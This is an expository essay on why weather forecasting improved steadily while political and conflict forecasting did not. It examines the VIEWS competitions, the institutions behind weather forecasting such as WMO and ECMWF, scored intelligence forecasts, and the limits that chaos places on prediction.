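VIEWS has run two competitions to test how much researchers can get out of these data. In the first, teams forecast how the monthly number of deaths in African conflicts would change between October 2020 and March 2021, for countries and squares. They also made forecasts for 2017 to 2019, using only earlier data.

The simplest rival was a rule that predicted no change anywhere. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most entries did worse than this rule on common measures. The competition's organisers had been more hopeful in *The Results of a Prediction Competition* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022), which concluded that models could predict changes in deaths better than a baseline model, and that there was some signal to find at a scale of months.

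How well the entries did depends on the baseline and the measure. All nine country-level entries beat a statistical model that the organisers supplied, but all nine lost to a forecast of "no change" on a measure that adds up the distance between the predicted and the actual change, with a penalty for getting the direction wrong. A few of the entries that made forecasts for squares beat "no change" on a version of that measure.

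A useful forecast can have a larger average error than a forecast of "no change". Suppose that deaths in a country stay level in nine months out of ten and jump by 100 in the other, and that nobody can tell which month it will be. A forecaster who predicts the average change, a rise of 10, is off by 10 in nine months and by 90 in the other, for an average error of 18. A forecast of "no change" is off by 100 once, for an average error of 10. If the errors are squared before averaging, the forecaster does better, with 900 against 1,000. Losing to "no change" on average error is therefore weak evidence that a model has no useful information, though it does mean that the model couldn't pick out the month of the jump.

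A few wars also had a large effect on the scores. Fighting in the Tigray region of Ethiopia killed more than 1,300 people in one month of the forecast period. The organisers found that changes in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique outweighed those in all the other countries. An average of all the entries beat the typical entry, as in weather and election forecasting, but the best individual models beat that average.

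### The second VIEWS competition

For the second competition, thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts in June 2024, covering July 2024 to June 2025. They had to give a range of possible death tolls, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. Hegre and colleagues wanted this because governments need to know about small chances of disaster. A forecast with a 1% chance of 120 deaths and one with a 60% chance of two deaths can both average 1.2 deaths.

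The main score extends the Brier score from yes-or-no events to quantities. For each possible death toll, it takes the forecast probability that the actual toll will be no higher, subtracts 1 if the actual toll was no higher or 0 if it was, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares, and lower is better. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of 101. If nobody dies, it scores 0.1² × 101 = 1.01. If 101 people die, it scores 0.9² × 101 = 81.81. For a forecast of a single number, the score is how many deaths it was off by.

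The organisers compared the entries with simple rules and also scored the rules on earlier years. The table gives some of their scores for countries.

| Rule | Average score, 2018–2023 | Score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will die | 56.8 | 53.5 |
| The last known month will repeat, with some random variation | 158.2 | 679.0 |
| Each month will be like one of the country's last 12 known months | 49.4 | 50.4 |
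| Each month will be like a random month anywhere in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 52.7 |

The rule closest to "no change", which repeated the last month's death toll, did worse than predicting peace everywhere. For 2023, it used the death toll of October 2022 as its forecast for every month. The rule based on a country's last 12 months, which VIEWS calls Conflictology, did best overall. The organisers added it later on the scoring committee's advice, though one team had already built its entry on the same idea.

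The "nobody will die" rule's score is the average number of deaths per country and month, which was 24 in 2018 and 121 in 2022. The task varies so much from year to year that scores from different years are not comparable, even for the same countries and the same measure.

In the standings PRIO published in February 2025, partway through the forecast period, Conflictology, a rule anyone could apply with a spreadsheet, was ahead of every entry for both countries and squares. Over the full period, Mittermaier and colleagues' models ranked first among the entries for squares, but that ranking compares them only with other entries, so it doesn't show that they beat Conflictology.

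They did beat the simple rules on earlier years. The table compares their main model with the best rule for each year, a demanding test because nobody could have known in advance which rule that would be.

| Year | Best simple rule | Mittermaier and colleagues' main model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.130 | 10% |
| 2019 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 5% |
| 2020 | 0.123 | 0.118 | 4% |
| 2021 | 0.928 | 0.925 | 0.4% |
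| 2022 | 1.131 | 1.127 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.223 | 0.215 | 4% |

The model's advantage almost disappeared in 2021 and 2022, when far more people died. A few very violent places made up most of the score in those years, and the model missed the scale of the violence there almost as badly as the simple rules did. Mittermaier and colleagues reply that nearly all squares have no deaths, which narrows the differences between scores. Their simulations suggest that small differences in score reflect sizeable differences in quality. Their model also ranked clearly ahead of the simple rules when they counted only countries that had violence in a given year.

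### What better data have bought

PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. These counts are hard to judge without a baseline, because a forecaster who copied the previous year's list might have done as well. For 2026 the system forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine, less than half the 59,600 already recorded for 2025, and PRIO warned that the system's forecasts tend to be conservative. The estimate for Sudan more than doubled in a month as the war there got worse, so the forecast was partly following events.

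Maps of VIEWS forecasts can also look like blurred maps of past violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 squares, but only seven squares had that many. The paper promotes a rival model, which predicted eight such squares, so the example may have been picked to favor that model.

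Results are more favourable in tests of whether there will be violence at all. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) compares the 2020 version of VIEWS and a newer neural network, HydraNet, with a "no change" forecast, in which violence continues where it is now and starts nowhere else. Both models did substantially better than "no change" on almost every measure. The exception was the Brier score, on which "no change" stayed competitive because it is right most of the time.

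Comparing HydraNet with VIEWS is also close to a withholding trial for politics. HydraNet uses only the places and times of past violence, while VIEWS also had political and economic data. HydraNet was still better at ranking the places where violence would occur, for all three types of violence tested. If the political and economic data had held much extra information, leaving them out should have made the rankings worse. But the two models also differ in method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. A clean trial would train the same model with and without each type of data.

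Supporters of the observations view can answer that the data political forecasters have added mostly record violence after it happens. A weather service with thousands of rain gauges but no barometers would also know where it usually rains but be poor at predicting when. Mittermaier and colleagues note that some of the apparent randomness of war may only reflect missing data, such as data on what the main actors want. If so, better measurements of intentions could greatly improve forecasts.

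Leaders have reasons to hide their intentions and can change their minds, so a better way to measure those intentions might reveal a plan that nobody carries out. Measurements of air pressure over the Pacific don't have these problems. Even with good measurements, political forecasters would still need a way to calculate what follows from them, as meteorologists did before they could use satellite data over the southern oceans.

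## The view that institutions made the difference

Supporters of this view credit the gains in weather forecasting to permanent organisations that paid for the work for decades, shared the data and published scores that anyone could compare. Measurements made over the Pacific, for example, reach forecasters in Europe because governments agreed to collect them and give them away. Political forecasters have had contests and research projects, but most of these ended within a few years, and few agencies check their own forecasts afterwards.

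### Sharing weather data

Forecasting more than a few days ahead requires observations from the whole globe, which no country can make alone. Riishojgaard, Zillman and colleagues (2021), in *WMO Data Exchange*, trace the exchange of observations back to a conference in Brussels in 1853 and to the International Meteorological Organization, founded in 1873. Governments replaced that non-governmental body with the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), whose 1947 convention made data exchange a central purpose.

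Satellites prompted the next step. In December 1961, twenty months after the launch of the first weather satellite, the UN General Assembly asked WMO how countries could use such technology to forecast better. According to WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50* (2013), an American, Harry Wexler, and a Soviet scientist, Viktor Bugaev, helped write the reply. It proposed a World Weather Watch, which would combine global observations, a fast telecommunications network and centres to turn the data into forecasts. WMO's members approved it in April 1963, with the support of both superpowers. Each country still owns and runs its own equipment, which the Watch coordinates.

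Countries share forecasts as well as data. Nine centres make their global forecasts available worldwide. The US National Hurricane Center regularly uses forecasts from five global centres, three of them foreign.

This system nearly broke down. In the 1980s several governments wanted their weather services to earn money, and some services began charging for data they had previously given away. Zillman (2019) recalls in *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40* that WMO was close to an international "data war" by the early 1990s. At WMO's 1995 congress, a group of delegates worked for weeks on a compromise. The congress adopted it on 21 June as Resolution 40, which reaffirmed free exchange as a fundamental principle and separated "essential" data from "additional" data.

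The exchange still has gaps. Riishojgaard and colleagues report that the coverage of ground-based observations had shrunk over the previous twenty years in many parts of the world, especially developing countries. A few space agencies can coordinate satellite data fairly easily, but ground data depend on 193 WMO members. WMO is therefore setting minimum standards for a basic global network and requiring members to exchange the network's data.

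### How ECMWF tests changes

ECMWF is the clearest case of a lasting organisation built to improve forecasts. According to its *Background and history*, European ministers asked a working group in 1967 to study cooperation in meteorology, and decided in November 1971 to create the centre. Its founding treaty took effect in 1975, and it began regular forecasts in August 1979. Member countries share the cost of its computer and scientists.

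Scientists at ECMWF test each proposed change to the forecast model in stages. They first try it alone in a reduced version of the system. If it passes, they test it with other changes in a more complete version. Finally, they test all the accepted changes together at full resolution. ECMWF then compares the new version with both measurements and its best estimates of the atmosphere. It tabulates the results separately for the northern hemisphere, the southern hemisphere and the tropics, so a loss in the tropics shows up even if the average improves.

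The new version then runs alongside the old one. For the 2026 upgrade, users received test forecasts starting with the 18 February run, according to ECMWF's *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* (2026). The new version replaced the old one on 12 May, which gave users twelve weeks to check that it worked with their software.

ECMWF also publishes comparisons with other centres, including unflattering ones. In their 2023 evaluation, Haiden and colleagues reported that ECMWF had a clear lead in forecasts of the upper air, but that some centres had overtaken it in shorter-range forecasts of conditions near the ground. Governments that fund ECMWF can use such figures to see what they are getting for their money.

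### What political forecasters are rewarded for

Commentators have little reason to care about accuracy if nobody scores their predictions. In Tetlock's study, the experts who appeared most in the media were the least accurate, according to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Tetlock suggests that journalists prefer people with striking views to people with good records because they want a good story.

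Vague language protects forecasters too. *Forecasting Tournaments* notes that "might happen" can mean any probability from 10% to 90%. When a predicted event doesn't happen, the forecaster can also say that it nearly did, or that it is still coming. Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would join a study that would score them.

Officials often avoid numbers as well. In 1961 American military planners privately gave a landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouraging. The landing failed. US intelligence analysts must now use specified phrases to express uncertainty, but readers can still disagree about what a report means. In one test, experienced analysts read intelligence reports and estimated the probability each report implied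 for particular events. Their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered.

Analysts have further reasons to be careful about what they put on record. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, describe how politicians blame agencies for missing one threat and then for raising a false alarm about another. The easiest response is to avoid repeating the last mistake. After a missed attack, analysts can sound the alarm more often. This catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms, and it doesn't make analysts any better at telling real threats from false ones. An agency can tell whether its analysts have improved only by scoring many of their forecasts.

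### Scored forecasts by Canadian analysts

The Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit allowed researchers to do this. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts, such as 1 out of 10 for an event they called very unlikely. These numbers appeared in internal drafts but not in the finished reports.

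The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.074 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 94% were on the right side of 50%. Always forecasting the average frequency of the events would have scored 0.24, so the analysts had a skill of about 0.69. They were too cautious, unlike Tetlock's overconfident experts. Mandel and Barnes tried a simple correction, turning a forecast of 75% into 90%, and 90% into certainty. It reduced the typical gap between the forecast probability and the actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. Mandel and Barnes worked out the correction from the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. But the unit could not have found that its analysts were too cautious without scoring their forecasts.

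Mandel and Barnes think accountability may partly explain the good scores. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous.

Tetlock and Mellers doubt that the two groups can be compared. Of the Canadian forecasts, 96% were for less than a year ahead, while many of Tetlock's were for five years ahead or more. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0.01 or better, which suggests that many were easy. Raters judged how hard each question was, but only after the outcome was known. The best teams in the IARPA tournament got similar scores over similar periods.

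The analysts also decided which predictions to write into their reports, although managers influenced the topics. They could leave out events they found hard to predict, whereas a weather centre has to forecast every place every day. Some of their predictions were too vague to score. The main result excludes the one-fifth of numerical forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, but including them raised the average score only to 0.090, so their exclusion does not explain the good result.

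In a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) collected 3,622 forecasts but could score only 2,013, which were again well calibrated and somewhat too cautious. Canada remains an exception in tracking its accuracy. Mandel and Irwin (2021) write that most intelligence organisations don't, and so don't know how good their forecasts are or what biases they have.

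The Canadian results suggest that official analysts can forecast well up to a year ahead. They don't show whether such forecasts improve over time, and the analysts had no regular scores to learn from.

### American prediction markets and tournaments

US agencies built a scoring system and then let it lapse. In 2010 IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened a prediction market on the government's classified network. Its prices served as forecasts, and participants traded with points rather than money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts.

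They also report that the market was more accurate than traditional intelligence reports on 99 questions, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. The reports gave no probabilities, so experienced analysts read them and estimated what they implied. On average, the market was 11 percentage points closer to the outcome than these estimates. But the analysts had also stated their own views before reading the reports, and those were about as accurate as the market. The market's lead may therefore have come mostly from the difficulty of turning vague prose into numbers.

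Few officials used the market. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports had ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the agencies, agreed to run the market and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's job is to research new methods rather than operate them permanently, and funding ended in 2020.

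Agencies used training materials from the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournament, but none of the people interviewed knew of a finished intelligence report that had used forecasts made with its methods. Cost was not the obstacle, since Tetlock and Mellers put the tournament's budget at $5 million a year, while the US spends tens of billions on intelligence.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why agencies had not adopted these tools.

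| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career reason to use the tools, and no office was responsible for them | 60% |
| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Analysts and officials did not know how accurate the tools were | 48% |
| The tools were hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust methods they could not follow | 8% |

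One interviewee said mid-level officials would fear a record of their mistakes. Another argued most major decisions don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. A third, a former analyst, had thought the market was for people without enough real work to do.

These figures reflect opinions about causes, and most of the interviewees already had some connection with the forecasting tools. The researchers inferred the obstacles from answers about how to make future programmes last. Still, the handover back to IARPA supports the most common answer, that no office was responsible.

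Many interviewees thought that a powerful official who wanted the forecasts could solve the problem. That solution would be fragile because the official might leave. A treaty binds ECMWF's member countries, and the centre's funding has outlasted the ministers who signed the treaty. Sixty per cent of interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Opponents feared that analysts would comply only as a formality.

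A State Department bureau that deals with drugs and law enforcement also used tournaments, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. But Arc Digital reported after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine that no US intelligence agency was running one. Tetlock said this was because the tournaments had embarrassed experienced professionals.

### The British Cosmic Bazaar and recent proposals

The British government started its own tournament, called Cosmic Bazaar, in 2020. By the time of Arc Digital's article, 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. About 200 took part regularly, using only public information to answer the 30 to 40 questions open at any time. The site ranks forecasters by accuracy, but the government doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the forecasts are or whether they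 have improved.

In the United States, researchers are still proposing what Britain has already tried. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes using crowd forecasting in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review by the American think tank fp21, concludes that forecasting methods are now good enough that it would be "irresponsible to ignore them". It adds that policymakers often ignore predictions, and that nobody knows how much policy would improve with better forecasts. In May 2026, RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* was still explaining how analysts could fit forecasting into their existing methods.

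### Did institutions come before the gains?

Critics of this view say that success came first and the institutions followed. They argue that governments paid for weather forecasting because it visibly worked, while political forecasting produced little worth funding. Supporters reply that the data exchange and the scoring came before most of the gains. The dates mostly support this reply.

| Date | Institution | Weather forecasting at the time |
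|---|---|---|
| 1873 | International Meteorological Organization founded | Forecasters worked by hand |
| 1963 | World Weather Watch approved | No centre ran regular global computer forecasts until 1974 |
| 1971 | Ministers decide to create ECMWF | Computers did not yet consistently beat human forecasters |
| 1979 | ECMWF begins regular forecasts | Useful forecasts had reached only two or three days ahead |
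| 1981 | ECMWF's long series of scores begins | Steady gains of about a day per decade follow |
| 1995 | Resolution 40 adopted | Those gains had been under way for over a decade |

Governments committed money to the World Weather Watch and ECMWF before anyone could forecast the weather well a week ahead. Some of their motives had little to do with past success. WMO and an international council of scientists launched the Global Atmospheric Research Program in 1967, and Matthias Heymann, a historian of science, begins its story with President Kennedy's call for scientific cooperation to ease political tension.

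The critics are right that the science came first. Tiempo y Clima (2025), the magazine of the Spanish meteorological society, attributes ECMWF's early success partly to atmospheric research in the preceding decades. Charney's 1950 forecasts had also shown that numerical weather prediction could work. The governments that founded ECMWF backed a promising method, and nobody had a comparable one for politics.

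Data exchange alone can't explain the gains either. Countries had been exchanging observations for about a century before forecasts improved quickly. Lynch cites the Norwegian meteorologist Sverre Petterssen, who said that progress before computers came in "homeopathic doses". Resolution 40 came too late to have started the improvement, and it mainly protected the exchange that already existed. Forecasts kept improving steadily while some services restricted their data, so any damage from the restrictions was too small to show in the long-run trend.

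The case for public scoring is also less clear than supporters suggest. ECMWF published scores while its forecasts were improving, so the order of events can't show whether scoring caused the gains.

There is better evidence that international organisation mattered. In 1979 the research programme that Heymann describes organised a worldwide observing effort, the Global Weather Experiment. Riishojgaard and colleagues show that ERA5's forecasts for Australia and New Zealand improved sharply around 1979 and stayed better because countries kept making the new observations. ERA5 uses the same system for every year, so better models can't explain the jump.

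ECMWF's early lead is further evidence. According to Tiempo y Clima, its forecasts were better than those of other centres almost from the start. Those centres knew the same physical laws and could use much the same exchanged observations, so the lead must have come largely from ECMWF's model, computer and staff, which its members had paid for together.

The American prediction market is also evidence against the critics. If governments simply funded what worked, they would at least have kept testing a tool that appeared to beat their own reports. Weather forecasts had ready customers, such as airlines and shipping companies, but many officials saw no use for more precise political probabilities.

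The weather institutions may also be hard to copy in political forecasting. A country loses little by sharing its air pressure readings and gets everyone else's in return, but publishing its assessment of a rival's plans may reveal its sources or prompt the rival to change them. That justifies keeping some assessments secret, but an agency could still score them internally or publish its average scores.

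No government has run an open, permanent programme of scored political forecasts for long enough to show whether one would bring steady gains. The VIEWS competitions come closest, since they publish the forecasts and the scores, but their entrants have struggled to beat simple rules.

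## The view that politics is harder to predict

Research teams in the VIEWS competitions had shared data, fast computers and public scores, and many still did worse than simple rules. One explanation is that wars and changes of government are inherently less predictable than the weather, so better feedback, data or organisation can help only a little. Weather forecasting also has a limit, which meteorologists usually put at about two weeks, but forecasts were well short of it during the decades of steady improvement. The explanation depends on political forecasters already being close to their own limit, and nobody has a comparable estimate for politics.

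### Chaos and the growth of errors

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow into large ones. The atmosphere follows fixed laws, yet two nearly identical states develop into completely different weather. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz made the idea famous with *Predictability* (1972), a talk in which he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. He proposed that tiny disturbances could change the order in which tornadoes and other weather events occur, without making tornadoes more common.

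Researchers can't rerun the real weather, so they run a computer model twice from slightly different starting states. One run stands for the real weather and the other for a forecast made from imperfect observations. The rate at which the two runs diverge shows how fast errors grow. Lorenz reported that errors in the large-scale weather pattern doubled about every three days. Lorenz (1975) gave a range of two to four days for most global models. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found doubling times of 33 to 37 hours in learned weather models.

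Suppose that errors double every two days and that a forecast is useful until its error reaches some fixed size. After *t* days, a starting error *E*₀ has grown to

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × 2^(*t*/2).

For the error to reach the fixed size one day later, the starting error must be 2^(−1/2) ≈ 0.71 times as large, or about 29% smaller. Gaining a second day requires cutting the remaining error by another 29%. The table shows the same calculation for other doubling times.

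| Errors double every | Cut in starting error for one extra day | Range gained by halving the starting error | Range gained by a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 hours | 38% | 1.5 days | 4.8 days |
| 2 days | 29% | 2 days | 6.6 days |
| 3 days | 21% | 3 days | 10 days |
| 4 days | 16% | 4 days | 13.3 days |

Meteorologists who cut the starting error by the same percentage every decade gain the same number of days of useful forecast every decade. If errors double every two days, gaining a day per decade requires cutting the starting error by only about 3.4% a year. This calculation is simplified, because real forecast models add errors of their own, but it explains how a series of small improvements could produce such a steady record.

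### Why the gains must end

Lorenz thought small features of the weather would eventually stop forecasters from gaining days by cutting the error. Errors in the positions of individual clouds double within hours. After a day or so, they also cause errors in the large-scale pattern, which then grow as if they had been there from the start. Lorenz estimated that halving the error in the fine detail, a formidable task, would extend forecasts by hours or less.

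The Oxford physicist Tim Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a worked example. Imagine perfect observations and a model that forecasts storms well for seven days, so that its only flaw is that it treats the air inside each grid box as uniform. Halving the width of the boxes lets the model calculate smaller features, but errors in those features grow twice as fast, so the range increases by only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and the total can never exceed

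7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Each halving of the boxes' width takes about eight times as much computation, because the model has four times as many boxes across the globe and needs twice as many time steps. After three halvings, the model would need about 500 times as much computation and would forecast 13.1 days ahead. All further halvings combined would add less than a day.

In an ordinary chaotic system, a smaller initial error always lets forecasters predict further ahead. In the kind Lorenz described in 1969, the range has a limit that they cannot extend "by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody had proved the equations of fluid motion behave this way.

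*Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the two-week figure to a separate source, a global model from the 1960s in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows eightfold in fifteen days.

Later experiments had similar results. For *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran ECMWF's 9 km model from six dates. For each date they made ten forecasts whose starting states differed by as much as the real uncertainty, and ten with differences a tenth as large. Even the smaller differences were enough to ruin a 15-day forecast. The main forecast from 24 December 2015 missed a cold spell in northern Europe. A run from a nearly identical starting state also missed it and put extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or slightly above.

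Zhang and colleagues estimated that current forecasts are useful for about ten days ahead, and that a tenfold cut in the starting error would add as many as five more. Mainz University's *The limits of weather forecasting* gives a similar estimate of four to five extra days if that error is cut by 80–90%. At the historical pace, gaining five more days would take about fifty years, so a limit of about two weeks would have left plenty of room for the gains since 1981.

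### Does the weather limit lie further out?

Lorenz said the conclusive proof that longer-range forecasting is possible would be a method that generally gave good results two weeks or more ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, produced such forecasts, but only with hindsight. They ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google, from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere. They then compared the forecast with what had happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. On average, the resulting adjustments were about as large as ordinary errors in such estimates.

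They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The average squared error ten days ahead fell by 86%, and the least improved forecast's error fell by 77%. In 61 cases they adjusted the starting state over 32 days, and the correlation stayed above 60%, the threshold for a useful forecast, for 27.5 days.

Weather centres could not use the method for real forecasts, because it requires data on the weather that followed. The adjustments may also have made up for GraphCast's flaws instead of correcting the starting state. To check, Vonich and Hakim ran Pangu-Weather, another learned model, from the adjusted states. Its squared error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference, but much of GraphCast's improvement was probably specific to that model.

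GraphCast also lacks the fast error growth that Lorenz's limit depends on. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned models lack it because they train on data too coarse to show clouds and other small features. The models learn the average effect of those features on larger-scale weather without simulating the features or their errors.

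Hassanzadeh and colleagues compared versions of Pangu-Weather that forecast in steps of different lengths. With 24-hour steps, small errors grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, as in a physical model, but forecasts were useful for only two days. The team found the same trade-off in a small artificial system, where they could control exactly what the training data contained.

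This weakens the case for a 30-day limit, since a model without clouds may be easier to predict than an atmosphere with them. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that errors in small features may have only a weak effect on the large-scale pattern, because their forecasts matched the real weather and not just another run of the same model. They also cite physical simulations in which errors took 17 days to level off in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

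Results from the newer systems that produce ensembles do not settle the question. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them on one five-day period in June 2021. Errors at large scales grew realistically, but the systems reproduced the fast early growth at small scales poorly. Three of the four began with small-scale differences about as large as they could get, so only NeuralGCM had much room to show that growth, and it did not.

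Learned models forecast the weather from about forty years of data, though a calculation cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that forecasting from past examples would take about 10³⁰ years of data. The calculation assumed that forecasters would need a past day that closely matched today, but learned models don't need one. Sceptics about political forecasting could be making the same kind of mistake about what is possible.

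### Why political limits may come sooner

Tetlock and colleagues set out the sceptics' case in their study of long-range forecasts. Sceptics argue that tiny events can change the course of history, that nobody can measure these events well enough to predict the change, and that nobody can tell whether other forces will then reverse it or amplify it. This resembles Lorenz's argument, but meteorologists can estimate how fast errors grow by rerunning a model of the atmosphere. Nobody has a good enough model of world politics to do the same, so political forecasters can't estimate how long their errors take to double.

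Politics also offers fewer cases to learn from. Data from a storm over Japan can improve forecasts of storms over Canada, because the same physics applies in both places. There are only about 200 countries, and their institutions and histories differ, so evidence from one may not apply to another.

The sizes of wars make the shortage worse. Their distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme cases are rare but common enough to dominate the total. Suppose, as an invented example, that every war kills at least 1,000 people and that a hundredfold increase in the death toll makes a war ten times rarer. One war in ten would then kill more than 100,000 people, and one in a hundred more than 10 million. Among 100 such wars, the 99 smaller ones would together kill about 10 million people, fewer than the largest alone. A forecaster could study dozens of wars without seeing one of the few that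 cause most of the deaths. The VIEWS entrants had a milder form of this problem in 2021 and 2022, when a few very violent places accounted for most of the score.

Some outcomes depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. If a cabinet is evenly split on whether to go to war, even a spy in the room could only put the chance of war at 50%. When the best possible forecast is *p*, the lowest expected Brier score is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 for an even split and 0.21 for a 70% chance. More training or computing can't lower that minimum, but new information can as the decision gets closer.

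Unlike storms, opponents also adapt when forecasters learn to recognise their behaviour. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a nuclear test in India, and the US government pressed India to call it off. India then hid its work more carefully, and its tests in May 1998 took American intelligence by surprise.

These arguments give reasons to expect poor political forecasts. They explain a lack of improvement only if forecasters were already near the limit of predictability, and Tetlock's experts were not, since statistical models beat them by a wide margin. In the IARPA tournament, short training courses and teamwork improved forecasts, so the volunteers had not reached the limit either.

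### Forecasts that change the outcome

A reflexive forecast can change the outcome because the people it concerns react to it. In 1995, for example, an American warning that India was about to test a bomb helped to prevent the test. People react to weather forecasts too. Palmer describes how relief agencies now send food and medicine ahead of a storm once its forecast probability passes a set threshold. This reduces the harm but doesn't change the storm, so meteorologists can still check the forecast against the weather.

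Sometimes a forecaster can't publish a correct number, because publishing the forecast changes the outcome. Suppose a war has a 60% chance if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance if mediators step in, and they step in only when the published forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then lowers the chance to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 60%.

The problem disappears if the reaction is gradual. Suppose instead that mediators try harder as the forecast rises, so that the chance of war is 60% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 40% is then correct, because 60 − 20 = 40. But the forecaster has to predict the mediators' reaction as well as the war.

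Forecasts that affect the events they predict also make scores misleading. A forecaster who prevents a war by publishing a 60% chance of it gets a Brier score of 0.36, worse than the 0.04 of one who said 20% and persuaded nobody. Agencies can avoid this by scoring forecasts that only a few officials see, but those officials may act on them too.

Forecasts probably have little effect on the outcomes of most tournament questions, because governments seldom change their plans in response to a forecasting website. Official warnings affect outcomes more, so the forecasts that governments most want are the hardest to score fairly.

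### Forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead

Tetlock and colleagues' long-range study shows that some political subjects are easier to predict than others. Tetlock questioned 13 people in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. In 1997 he questioned 34, including 11 specialists in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes or secession. Both groups forecast which of about 20 countries would become declared nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions.

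The researchers compared the forecasters with two baselines. One assumed nothing would change, and the other gave every country the average frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Subject | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
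| | Others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | Average frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Average frequency | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| | "No change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At 25 years, the nuclear specialists had a skill of 0.50 against the average frequency, while the border specialists had a skill of about 0.12, no better than the others. The nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 72% to countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. When the nuclear specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others, so they did not get this result by raising more false alarms.

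Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear weapons are easier to forecast because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, while the causes of border changes are less clear. They also think someone could reproduce most of the specialists' judgement by asking a few questions, such as whether a country has a weapons programme, feels threatened or could be stopped by outside pressure. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

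The specialists' advantage rests on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers, so the statistical test, which treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, overstates the strength of the evidence. The advantage did survive some changes to the record, including rescoring the forecasts as if Iran had also built a bomb.

Another question, asked in 1997, was whether nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years. The nuclear specialists put the chance at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. They would have scored worse if any had been, and we can't tell from one run of history which group had the better estimate.

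Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalises forecasters much more than the Brier score does for giving tiny chances to disasters that then happen. Lower is better on both scores. If a war breaks out, forecasts of 1% and 5% get similar Brier scores, 0.98 and 0.90, but logarithmic scores of 4.6 and 3.0.

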